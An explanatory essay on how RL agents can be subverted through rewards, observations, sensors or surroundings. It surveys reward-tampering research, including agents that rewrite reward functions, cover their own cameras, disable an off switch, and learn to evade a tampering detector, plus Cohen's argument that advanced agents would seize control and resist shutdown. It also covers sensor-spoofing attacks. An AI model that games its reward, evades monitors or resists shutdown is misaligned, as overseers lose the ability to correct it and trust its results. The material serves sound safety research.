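# The cost of subverting an AI agent through its rewards, observations, sensors or physical surroundings

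## Where an agent's objective can be altered, and what counts as cost

An AI agent acts in steps, taking in information, picking an action, and then taking in new information about what followed. In reinforcement learning, one of the main ways to build such agents, the designers express the task as a numerical reward, and the agent learns to maximize its total reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides the designers' job into building an agent that is good at collecting reward and building a process that rewards the right things. Even a very capable agent will do the wrong thing if the process rewards the wrong thing or if the agent receives false information.

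An attacker can subvert an agent just by changing what it receives. Reinforcement-learning theorists, vehicle-security engineers and AI-safety researchers have all studied what such changes take, but they measure it in different units, so their results are hard to set side by side. A comparison requires identifying where a change can enter and defining "cost".

### One step of a delivery robot

Take a robot that carries groceries along a city pavement. Starship's *What can we help you with?*, a help page from a maker of such robots, lists twelve cameras, ultrasonic sensors, radar and GPS. One step of the robot's work runs like this:

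1. The world is in some state, *s*: where the robot, the kerb and the pedestrians are, how bright the light is, how wet the ground.
2. Sensors pick up part of that state as physical signals, such as light, echoes and satellite radio.
3. Software turns the signals into an observation, *o*: the numbers on which the robot will act, for instance its own coordinates and an obstacle two metres ahead.
4. The policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action, *a*, from the observation. Here it picks "brake".
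5. A reward process computes the reward, *r*, perhaps a point for a delivered bag and a large penalty for a collision. The world moves to its next state, and the loop starts again.

The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition dynamics, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which give the probability of each next state *s′* after action *a* in state *s*. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The value of a policy is its expected total reward. Most papers multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ, a number below 1, so that a reward far in the future counts for less than the same reward now. In a plain MDP the agent sees the state itself, but a robot only ever sees an observation *o*. The partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds this distinction between state and observation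 to the model.

A manipulation can enter the loop through four channels. The crudest is the physical world, where someone changes *s*, the sensors report the change correctly, and the policy responds to a scene its designers did not plan for. This can also happen by accident. Fortune (2025) reports that one of Serve Robotics' delivery robots in Los Angeles froze in front of a pet baby goat, an animal its training data had not covered. Someone who wanted to stop the robot could have used the same animal deliberately. Some changes to the world alter the transition dynamics as well as the state. If someone makes a pavement slippery, for example, the same command to brake leads to a different next state.

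An attack on the sensor channel falsifies the signal without changing the physical world. For example, a transmitter that imitates GPS satellites can make the robot's receiver report a position one street away. Engineers call this sensor spoofing, as distinct from jamming, which overwhelms the true signal so that the sensor reports nothing useful.

Further along the loop is the observation channel, where data can be altered after the sensors have measured correctly but before the policy receives it. For example, a malicious program on the robot's computer could delete a pedestrian from the list of obstacles. The reward channel is at the end of the step. If the reward process credits a delivery for every bag the robot drops at the depot gate, a robot that is still learning will learn to drop bags there.

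The channels differ in where the change enters, though the effect on the robot may be the same. If a pedestrian is missing from the observation, the policy will drive on, whether the cause is odd clothing, a dazzled camera or an edited file. These attacks differ in their cost and the access they require. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) formally defines attacks on state, observation, action and reward, and treats false sensor signals and edited numbers as a single kind of attack. That is reasonable for a theorem about policies, since a policy receives the same input either way, but it hides the difference between buying a transmitter and breaking into a computer. The paper's action attacks replace the policy's command on its way to the motors, which overrides the agent but leaves its objective unchanged. *Enhancing Security in Deep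 Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds attacks that rewrite the policy's own parameters, which replace the agent rather than mislead it.

### The outside attacker and the agent itself

Two kinds of actor can use these channels. One is an outside attacker, which may want the robot to do as badly as possible or to behave in a particular way, which the literature calls the target policy and writes π†. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) reviews 71 papers on deceiving the sensors of cars, drones and other robotic vehicles. It reports that work in this field usually assumes the attacker cannot access the vehicle's settings or install software, and can only change the surroundings or interfere with the sensors. Such an attacker would have to break into the system to alter the observation or the reward directly.

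The other actor is the agent itself, and it needs no malice either. It maximises the reward it receives, which Everitt and colleagues call the observed reward. They distinguish this from the intended reward, which would track the task the designers had in mind. If an action raises the observed reward without any progress on the task, the agent has a reason to take it. The agent might change the rule that computes the reward (reward-function tampering) or feed that rule false information (reward-input tampering). In their hypothetical example of false input, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving.

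The same channel can be easy for a passer-by to alter and impossible for the agent itself, or the reverse. A passer-by cannot reach a reward program inside a locked machine or on a company server. An agent that can write files on the computer where that program runs may be able to change it with one action among the thousands it takes anyway. Physical surroundings are often easier for the passer-by, who can put a cardboard box on the pavement at no cost, while a wheeled robot without an arm cannot. An estimate of the cost of reward manipulation should therefore specify who is doing it and what they can already reach.

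The two also face different costs. An attacker spends money and time and risks arrest, while an agent mostly gives up the reward it could have earned by doing the task during the steps it spends on tampering. Everitt and colleagues point out a further cost that only the agent bears. When the agent and its reward function share the same observations, falsifying them also deprives the agent of accurate information, which it may need to collect reward later. In one of their examples, an agent sticks pictures of diamonds over part of its own camera lens, and every picture covers something real. This cost disappears if the reward function has a separate camera.

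### Training and deployment

When a manipulation happens matters as much as where. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on machine learning by whether they happen during training, when the system is still learning, or during deployment, when people are using it. For agents, whether an attack through the reward channel can work at all depends on the stage.

Rewards shape the policy during training, so an outside attacker who alters them (reward poisoning) changes what the agent learns, and the change remains after the attacker has gone. After training, many operators freeze the policy, meaning that it no longer learns. A frozen policy is a fixed rule, π(*a* | *o*), whose only input is the observation. Suppose a robot's rule is to brake when the observation shows an obstacle less than two metres ahead, and to drive on otherwise. If an attacker rewrites the reward program so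 that every collision earns 100 points, the robot still brakes, because its rule doesn't refer to points. If an attacker instead edits the observation so that an obstacle one metre away reads as five metres away, the robot drives into it.

This is why research on reward poisoning has concentrated on training, as Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) explain in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*. They also study an important exception. Some agents run on a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which takes a record of recent observations, actions and rewards as input. The agent learns how to behave in a new task from that record, while its parameters stay fixed. False rewards in the record change its actions because the reward is part of what it observes. Fixed parameters are therefore weak evidence that an agent is immune to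 reward manipulation. Agents that keep updating their parameters in use, the case Everitt and colleagues model, are also vulnerable.

Theoretical results need some care here, because an attack can count as successful without changing what the agent does. McMahan and colleagues allow attacks on the reward of a fixed policy, and their attacker often aims to minimize the reward the victim receives. Against a robot with a frozen policy, such an attack can succeed completely by damaging the record of rewards, while the robot makes its deliveries exactly as before. The damage could still matter later, for instance if the operator uses the record to decide which policy to keep.

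Attacks during training and deployment also differ in how long the attacker must stay active. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha and Radanovic, 2020) studies an attacker who changes rewards or transition dynamics while the agent learns, to teach it a target policy. Once the agent has learned that policy and training has stopped, the attacker can leave. Someone who deceives a frozen policy through its observations must repeat the deception each time they want it to have an effect. If the agent runs for long enough, a small cost per step can add up to more than a large one-off cost.

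### Units of cost

The literature counts cost in at least six units, and no exchange rate connects them.

Theorists mostly measure cost by the size of the change: how far the altered reward or image is from the true one, or how far the transition probabilities have moved. The framework of Rakhsha and Radanovic accepts several such measures, since the optimal attack depends on which one the attacker minimises. These measures are useful for comparing attacks on the same channel but mean little across channels, because a change of 0.1 in a reward and a change of 0.1 in a pixel's brightness have no common scale.

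Attacks are easier to compare by the number of steps they alter. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) report attacks that leave the agent with a poor policy by corrupting the reward in only a small fraction of training steps. The attacker knows neither the learning algorithm nor the dynamics of the environment. Counting altered steps does not, however, measure the size of each change.

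An attack's cost in money appears mainly in work on physical sensors. Simulation studies rarely mention money and instead assume the attacker has access, which can be the larger expense. NIST lists what an attacker may need to control, including training data, the inputs to a deployed model, its parameters and its source code. It grades the attacker's knowledge separately, from white-box attacks (full knowledge of the system) through grey-box to black-box attacks (almost none). *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) notes that the tiny digital changes common in research on observations require real-time access to the agent. An alteration too small for a person to see may therefore depend on a break-in that costs more than the rest of the attack.

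An attacker can also substitute knowledge for effort. According to *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an attacker who adapts to the learner's internal state can force a target policy in polynomial time, whereas a simple attack that ignores that state takes exponential time. Polynomial time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, while exponential time multiplies with each increment in size and soon becomes impractical. Working out which changes to make also takes computation, which is a separate cost. McMahan and colleagues prove that an attacker can plan the best attack on a fixed policy in polynomial time, so computation alone will often be a weak barrier.

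An attacker also risks detection. McMahan and colleagues handle this with a set of permitted manipulations, limited by what is physically possible and by what would look suspicious. An altered image, for example, must resemble the true one. This is convenient mathematically, but it treats every manipulation in the set as carrying no risk and rules out all others. Real suspicion comes in degrees, and it depends on what people are used to seeing go wrong. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* describes two delivery-robot crashes in March, two days apart, in which the glass of a bus shelter was hard for the robot to make out. In one of them, three internal sensors had also failed at the same moment. Neither crash involved an attacker, but if an attacker had caused the next one, investigators would already have had an innocent explanation for it.

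Vehicle engineers have tried to combine several units into a single score. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) summarises the methods allowed by the car-industry security standard ISO/SAE 21434, one of which rates an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. In the points scheme of EVITA, a project on vehicle security, more than six months of work adds 19 points, needing several kinds of custom-built equipment adds 9, and a total of 25 or more puts an attack in the hardest class. The scheme also combines ratings sensibly, using the easiest route when an attacker has a choice and the hardest step when every step is necessary. But the weights are a matter of judgement, and different weights would rank attacks in a different order.

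The standard also allows a simpler method based on distance, which rates an attack as more feasible the more remotely someone can carry it out. The attack by the passer-by with the cardboard box scores close to zero on the points scheme, which makes it about as feasible as an attack can be, but the distance method ranks it among the least feasible because the passer-by has to be there in person. *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards* cites an earlier analysis which found that the standard's three rating methods are neither equivalent nor interchangeable, and that choosing among them carelessly can lead to bad decisions about risk.

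The ranking of two channels can depend on whether cost is measured in money or in the risk of being noticed. In a single table, Xu and colleagues compare ways of deceiving a vehicle by the price of the device and by whether the victim could notice it. Stickers that mislead a camera cost less than $100, but people can see them. Equipment that projects false laser points into a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, costs more than $1,000 and can stay hidden. The review classes both as sensor spoofing, although a sticker changes the physical scene and the camera records that scene correctly. Altering the physical scene therefore costs less money here than attacking the sensor, but is more likely to be noticed.

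Even "risk of detection" covers two risks in that comparison, that someone notices the trick and that someone catches the attacker. An attacker who mainly fears being caught would prefer the sticker, which is visible but can take effect when whoever put it up is miles away. The projector would suit an attacker more worried about the trick being discovered, because it is hard to notice, although somebody has to operate it within range of the vehicle. The prices cover only buying or setting up the device, not the weeks someone may have spent finding a pattern that fools the camera's software.

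## Formal models of agents that tamper with their own reward

An agent that can tamper with its own reward process will do so only if it has an incentive, which depends on what it maximises and how far ahead it plans. Several groups have built mathematical models to work out when this incentive exists and how a designer could remove it.

### Two reward functions and a diagram

Everitt and colleagues add a variable for the reward function to an ordinary MDP. They write the reward as R(*S*; Θ), where *S* is the state and the parameter Θ determines how states are rewarded. The intended parameter, Θ\*, describes the task the designers want done. The implemented parameter, Θₜ, is the one in the reward program at step *t*. The agent's observed reward is then R(*S*ₜ; Θₜ), and its intended reward is R(*S*ₜ; Θ\*). Θₜ can change between steps, either because the user corrects it or because the agent's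 actions affect it.

A user's correction and an agent's hack both give Θ a new value, so the mathematics alone doesn't define which changes are tampering. The designers have to state the conditions under which they expect the implemented reward function to come to match the intended one, such as that only the user edits the program. Reward-function tampering means breaking those conditions.

The paper uses a causal influence diagram to find out whether an agent has a reason to tamper. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamond-shaped nodes are its rewards, and round nodes are everything else. Arrows show what can causally affect what. Two routes lead from the first action to the next reward. One goes through the state, as when the agent moves a diamond to where the user wants it. The other goes through Θ, as when the agent rewrites the program. An agent can have a reason to influence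 a variable only if that variable lies on a directed path from one of the agent's actions to one of its rewards.

This test can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one. If no path runs from the actions through Θ to the rewards, changing Θ cannot increase the agent's reward, whatever the probabilities are. If there is a path, changing Θ might increase the reward, but not if, for example, the program already gives the maximum reward in every state. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) calls a graph "compatible with" an incentive if some choice of probabilities would produce it. Finding out whether the actual probabilities do so requires calculating with them.

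### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time and pushes objects around. The board holds one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. At each step the agent observes a reward of

Θ(diamond) × diamonds in the goal area + Θ(rock) × rocks in the goal area,

where each Θ is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The program starts with these the wrong way round. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects them. Elsewhere on the board are two tiles, one for each parameter, and standing on a tile flips its parameter's sign.

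Once the agent has finished pushing things around, its rewards per step depend on which plan it followed:

| Plan | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, deliver the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user, deliver both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Set both parameters to +1, deliver everything | 3 | −1 |

An optimal standard agent follows the third plan, which gives it the most observed reward but leaves the user worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

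That ranking assumes there is enough time. Suppose honest work earns *r* per step over an episode (one run of the task) of *m* steps. Tampering takes a one-off detour of *k* steps, during which the agent earns nothing, and afterwards it earns a higher reward *r′* per step. Leaving aside the time spent pushing objects, the detour pays when

*r′*(*m* − *k*) > *r* · *m*, or equivalently *m* > *k* · *r′* / (*r′* − *r*).

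With *r* = 1 and *r′* = 3, tampering earns more than honest work only if the episode is more than one and a half times as long as the detour. A ten-step detour yields 6 points in a 12-step episode, against 12 for honest work, and 270 points in a 100-step episode, against 100. The agent forgoes 10 points during the detour however long the episode is, so the relative loss shrinks in longer episodes, from a tenth of what honest work would earn over 100 steps to a hundredth over 1,000.

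Discounting has the opposite effect. In a run with no fixed end and a discount factor γ, the detour earns more discounted reward when γ*ᵏ* · *r′* > *r*. If tampering triples the reward, an agent with γ = 0.9 will take a detour of up to 10 steps, and an agent with γ = 0.99 will take one of up to 109. A myopic agent, with γ = 0, maximizes only its next reward and won't take a detour of any length.

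### Removing the reason to change the reward function

According to Everitt and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem, while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent evaluate every imagined future with its current reward function. A standard agent adds up R(*S*ₜ; Θₜ), using whatever function will be in place at each later step, while an agent using current-reward-function optimisation adds up R(*S*ₜ; Θ_now). If the second agent currently values diamonds and considers editing its reward function to reward rocks, it scores the resulting pile of rocks with its current function and so sees no benefit in the edit.

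The agent's later choices will follow whatever reward function it holds at that point. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its present function from everyone, including the user. On the board above, where the program starts out wrong, this agent walks around the user and collects rocks. Its intended reward is −2 per step, worse than that of the agent that tampers. An agent that instead plans as if its present function will govern all its future actions neither avoids the user nor seeks out the tiles. It meets the user on its way, accepts the correction and collects the diamond. However, it does nothing to protect a good reward function from accidents.

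Even the second design assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The design also assumes that rewards depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force. For the agent that plans around future changes, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might edit the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

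Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested the idea on a version of the board where the agent can push around the words that define its reward. The words initially rewarded diamonds, but there were more rocks. A standard agent quickly learned that it could get more reward by changing the definition, while the current-reward-function agent left it alone. The standard agent collected more observed reward but was much worse at gathering diamonds, so an operator who compared the two by observed reward would have picked the wrong one. The remedy requires an agent that can use its reward function to evaluate imagined outcomes. Everitt and his colleagues expect this ability to be fairly easy to add to agents that plan with a model of the world, and harder to add to those that learn by trial and error without one.

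The choice of learning algorithm can also determine whether an agent tampers, even if nobody intended it to. In its safety gridworlds, DeepMind (2017) tested two standard algorithms on a task with an off switch that could interrupt them and a button that disabled the switch. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow went straight to the goal. Rainbow descends from Q-learning, a family of algorithms that Everitt and colleagues suggest may naturally ignore future changes to their own behaviour.

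Another remedy is to have the agent learn the intended reward function as a fact about the world, and to design the agent so that its actions cannot change the answer it expects to reach. In one version, the agent infers the reward function directly from what the user says and does. This gives it a reason to visit the user early but no reason to falsify the evidence. But its designers must specify in advance how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants, and if they get this wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction. In another version, the agent works out what the reward function would have become if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy instead. Both versions can require a lot of computation, and both give the agent a reason to seek information, which it could do in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user by force.

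### The delusion box

Securing the program that computes an agent's reward is little use if the agent controls the program's inputs. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical "delusion box", a device that lets an agent set its own inputs directly. A reinforcement-learning agent would use it because, as LessWrong's *delusion box* entry explains, the agent's goal depends only on its inputs. An input that indicates maximum reward therefore fully satisfies that goal, whatever happens in the outside world.

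The paper compared four kinds of agent, which sought reward, a goal, accurate predictions or knowledge. It then added a second danger by letting the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau found that, under reasonable conditions, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to keep its code intact, because once the box supplies its reward, it only has to survive. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as expected, since it can learn little about the world from a box that shows it what it has put there itself.

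Everitt and colleagues model reward-input tampering with a separate parameter for the link between the state and the observation. In their example, a version of the rocks and diamonds environment, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward program counts the diamonds visible in the goal area. Each visit to a special tile adds a picture of a diamond to the agent's camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four squares with pictures and then walking to the goal area, although the board has only one real diamond. Current-reward-function optimisation doesn't prevent this, because the agent leaves the reward function unchanged and feeds it false information.

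One remedy lets the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, a designer can reward only that sequence. On this board, the sequence is one step up, one step right, then stop. The proof is sound but has little practical use, as the paper more or less acknowledges, because a designer who knows the right actions could program them directly. The remedy also doesn't protect the reward function itself, since the original function can no longer penalize the agent once the agent has replaced it.

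Bill Hibbard proposed a more practical remedy, which computes the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that pastes a picture of a diamond over its own lens still knows that it did so, so the reward function will not count the picture as a diamond. This works only if the function can interpret the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 and stores this as (0.9, 0.1). If further training changes the encoding so that the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9), the function will reward the opposite behaviour. The observations must also reveal progress on the task at least some of the time. According to *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, the approach needs an accurate model of the environment, but an agent without one will have simpler problems, such as failing to recognise dangerous objects.

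### When any reward might be false

The remedies so far assume that designers know which part of the system the agent might tamper with. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues ask what an agent could do if any reward it sees might be wrong. Their corrupt-reward MDP adds a corruption function, C, to the ordinary MDP, so that an agent in state *s* with true reward *ṙ* observes C(*s*, *ṙ*). In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state C returns 1 whatever the true reward. The model does not distinguish between tampering, sensor faults and gaming. It also covers a real agent, trained by Amodei and Clark on a boat-racing game, that lost every race because it kept circling a lagoon to hit the same targets.

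The paper measures failure by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with one that knew its environment from the start. Its main negative result is a "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no policy can have a worst-case regret less than half that of the worst policy. The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but with no known connection between observed and true reward, it can't tell whether the cake reward is the false one.

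Some restriction on corruption is therefore necessary. The paper assumes that the designers guarantee that a set of safe states, such as those inside the laboratory, is free of corruption, and that at most *q* of the remaining states are corrupt. It rejects a limit on how far observed reward can depart from true reward, because an agent in the shower may observe full reward when the true reward is zero. This matters for comparisons of cost, since work on outside attackers often measures a manipulation by the difference between observed and true reward.

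The restriction is not enough by itself, even in an easy environment with no traps and plenty of rewarding states. In some environments that meet all these conditions, an agent that tries to maximise true reward and treats what it observes only as evidence still has an average regret per step that approaches 1 − 1/|*S*|, where |*S*| is the number of states and rewards run from 0 to 1. With 100 states that is 0.99, no better than an agent that chases observed reward. This happens because the agent can observe a state's reward only in that state, so it never gets evidence against a falsely high reward in a corrupt state.

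One approach, which the paper calls decoupled reinforcement learning, is to let the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. A person might occasionally carefully evaluate a situation, or the agent might learn from stories about what people value. Such evidence can sometimes remove the problem completely. The other approach is to optimise less hard. In quantilisation, the agent chooses at random among states with high observed reward instead of always going to the highest. If 100 states look good and 2 of them are corrupt, a random choice lands on a corrupt one 2% of the time, whereas a maximiser may go there every time. Quantilisation helps only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

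### The argument that advanced agents would intervene

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne went further in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), arguing that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its reward. Cohen explained the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the "distal" hypothesis, that reward is the number on the box, and the "proximal" hypothesis, that reward is the number the camera sees.

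The agent can tell them apart by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will follow the paper, so the agent will drop the distal hypothesis and start maximising what the camera sees. The best way to do this over the long run is to make sure nobody can ever get between it and the camera. The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
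2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out considering the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experimenting is cheap.
5. Its range of possible actions is rich enough that some plan would give it lasting control.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, such as people trying to stop it, in any contest it is possible to win.

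The fourth assumption most directly concerns how much reward the agent must give up to test a hypothesis. Cohen considers it very likely to hold, since a brilliant agent can usually think of a test that sacrifices little reward. The time horizon matters here too. As a rough example, suppose a test sacrifices one point of reward, the proximal hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, and acting on it would add one point per step. With 1,000 steps left, the test is worth about 100 points. If the agent cares only about its next five rewards and gives the hypothesis a one-in-a-billion chance, it should not run the test.

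The experiment with the piece of paper takes little effort, but acting on its result by taking over is, by Cohen's own account, very hard, because anything short of full control would lead people to switch the agent off. In this argument, the enormous effort is still worthwhile because the agent's horizon is so long that even a tiny increase in the chance of keeping maximum reward justifies it. Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Decoder that deploying such an agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's continued survival.

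Some replies dispute the assumptions, which Cohen accepts can fail. An agent that cares about only a few rewards would sacrifice a lot by experimenting, relative to what it could gain. A chess program would never spend time on explanations involving computers on Earth, because "I get reward for winning" is so much simpler. The interviewers also suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the agent could adopt a slightly more complicated proximal hypothesis, in which reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "doesn't count" button. He thought it worth investigating whether enough such complications would make the agent dismiss the hypothesis.

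Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target* and a follow-up by another writer raise a more basic objection. They argue that training uses reward to select among policies, much as a breeder selects among dogs, and that the resulting policy need not want reward or even know about it. Cohen replied that an agent facing new tasks has to learn what counts as success while it works, so it must treat some of its observations as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with those observations. This reply is strong for agents that read their rewards while working, like the transformer agents described in the previous section, but weaker for a frozen policy trained on one narrow task, which can do well without modeling where its reward came from.

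Cohen also doubted that the argument applies to less capable agents, since they would expect people to shut them down. But language-model agents far less capable than those in the argument have tampered with tests and scoring programs, so small-scale tampering evidently requires much less capability than the tampering the argument describes.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an agent to which this conclusion does not apply, because it comes to believe, correctly, that nothing it does to the outside world will affect its reward. The agent learns to obtain at least as much reward as a human mentor while consulting the mentor less and less. The result depends on a formal assumption about how the agent models the world, and the theoretical agents it is based on cannot be computed.

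### Tampering in a simulated 3D world

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulator in which agents can tamper with their reward by moving objects. An agent collects apples in a 3D world and receives its reward through a "register", a pair of blocks whose distance apart stores the number. The agent can push or carry these blocks like any other object, which changes the reward it reads. Moving one block corrupts the reading briefly, while moving the other corrupts it from then on.

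In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a range of agents in an environment where small apples were worth 1 point and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
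|---|---|---|
| Secure reward channel, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |

The agent in the first row had nothing to gain from the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, which gives a baseline for accidents. The standard agent went straight for the blocks and ignored the apples.

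The approval agents learn from a supervisor's score for each action. The score already accounts for long-term consequences, so the agent can be fully myopic, with γ = 0. These agents tampered when a register lay on their route to the apples, but did not take a detour to reach one. This matches the detour arithmetic, in which a myopic agent accepts no detour.

Decoupled approval removes the remaining incentive to tamper. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other. Suppose the supervisor scores honest work at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent reads next. An ordinary approval agent reads 1 after working and 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent tampers half the time, the tampering raises the scores it reads for both actions by 5 on average.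 It reads 6 for work and 5 for tampering, which preserves the correct margin of 1. The proof shows that, in general, the added amount cancels out of the average update because it is independent of which action the agent asks about.

Decoupling's guarantee holds only if tampering raises all scores by the same amount, whatever the agent asked about. The researchers acknowledge that this condition fails in many realistic cases. For example, an assistant that persuades its user to enjoy addictive games raises the score for recommending games in particular, and decoupling gives no guarantee against that. The supervisor must also judge long-term consequences accurately. In the experiments, a neural network trained on the true rewards made these judgments, but such a network would not be available in practice.

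The detector caught all tampering by an agent that had trained without it. But a new agent, trained against the detector with a penalty for suspected tampering and an early end to the episode, learned to move the blocks a little at a time. It tampered without triggering a shutdown in 46% of episodes.

The detour inequality describes an agent that already knows tampering is possible, so it leaves out the exploration a learning agent needs to discover this. Kumar and colleagues report that REALab agents never explored enough to discover tampering when the registers were too far from the apples, and the researchers had to adjust the distance to get any tampering to study. The exploration needed can grow quickly with the number of moves. If only one sequence of ten moves works and there are four possible moves at each step, random exploration finds it about once in a million tries. An agent that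 can reason about its situation, or whose single actions have large effects, would need far fewer tries.

### The price the models leave out

That adjustable distance is the closest this literature comes to measuring how hard tampering is, though the researchers treated it as a nuisance. A causal influence diagram has the same arrow from action to reward function whether the change takes one keystroke or a year of work. The corrupt-reward MDP accounts for the number of corrupt states but not the effort needed to reach them. Everitt and colleagues leave effort out because they want designs that stay safe however capable the agent becomes, and they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most locks and encryption. For agents of limited ability, though, the effort required may determine whether they tamper.

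The detour inequality accounts only for the time tampering takes, but it can be extended to include the risk of failure. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that after a failure someone shuts the agent down, so it earns nothing more. Tampering then increases expected reward only if *p* · *r′*(*m* − *k*) > *r* · *m*, which is impossible unless *p* is greater than *r*/*r′*. If tampering triples the reward, an agent with a 30% chance of success should never try, however long the episode. If success were certain, a lock that lengthened the detour to 1,000 steps would deter the agent only in episodes of up to 1,500 steps.

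The share of tampering attempts a detector must stop to deter an agent depends on how much the agent can gain by tampering. In the REALab experiments, the standard agents' observed returns were roughly 300 times larger than those available from honest work, so a detector would have had to stop more than 99% of attempts to give tampering a lower expected return than honest work.

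## Mathematical results on how much an outside attacker must change

Theorists who study outside attackers measure the effort an attack takes, which models of reward tampering leave out. They usually add up the sizes of all the changes an attacker makes while the agent learns. They have found that an attacker who can alter rewards often has to alter very few of them, although in some environments a small total change is not enough.

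### Why efficient learners are cheap to mislead

The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, a learning problem named after slot machines. The learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms. Each arm gives random rewards with a fixed average that the learner has to discover. A news site can use a bandit algorithm to choose which article to show, counting clicks as reward.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees each choice a learner makes and the resulting reward, and can lower that reward before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to settle on one inferior option, or arm. Against two popular algorithms, the attack cost, defined as the sum of the reductions, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, *T*, so going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles it.

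The attacker needs to change little because a good learner soon learns to choose arms that look bad only rarely. Suppose article A earns 0.1 more clicks per showing than article B, and the attacker wants the site to show B. Taking slightly more than 0.1 off A's rewards makes B look better. The learner still tries A occasionally, and the attacker must reduce the reward each time, but an efficient learner makes only about log *T* such tries in *T* rounds. If it tries A 50 times in a million rounds, the attacker's reductions total a little over 5, and the learner shows B the other 999,950 times.

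Raising B's rewards would change the learner's preference just as well, but the attacker would have to add about 0.1 every time the learner showed B, or about 100,000 over the same million rounds. Lowering A's rewards takes a smaller total change because a learner with low regret rarely makes choices that look inferior. Once A looks inferior, the attacker has to change rewards only in the few rounds when the learner shows A.

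By the same logic, an attacker must change more to subvert an inefficient learner. Rakhsha and Radanovic simulated attacks on two learning algorithms in small environments. Against UCRL, which makes mistakes less and less often, the average amount the attacker changed per step kept falling. The other algorithm was a Q-learner that kept taking random actions at a constant low rate. The average levelled off in that case, so the total kept growing in proportion to time. Constant exploration is an awkward defence, though, because the learner also loses reward on its random actions when nobody is attacking.

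Jun and his colleagues tested their theory on two arms whose average rewards differed by 0.1. The attacker knew nothing about these averages in advance. The first learner used ε-greedy, which picks the arm that looks best except for occasional random tries that become rarer over time. It chose the worse arm in 6 of 10,000 rounds without an attack and in 9,994 under attack. The second learner used UCB, which favours arms it has tried little. It chose the worse arm in 156 of 10 million rounds without an attack and in all but 2 under attack.

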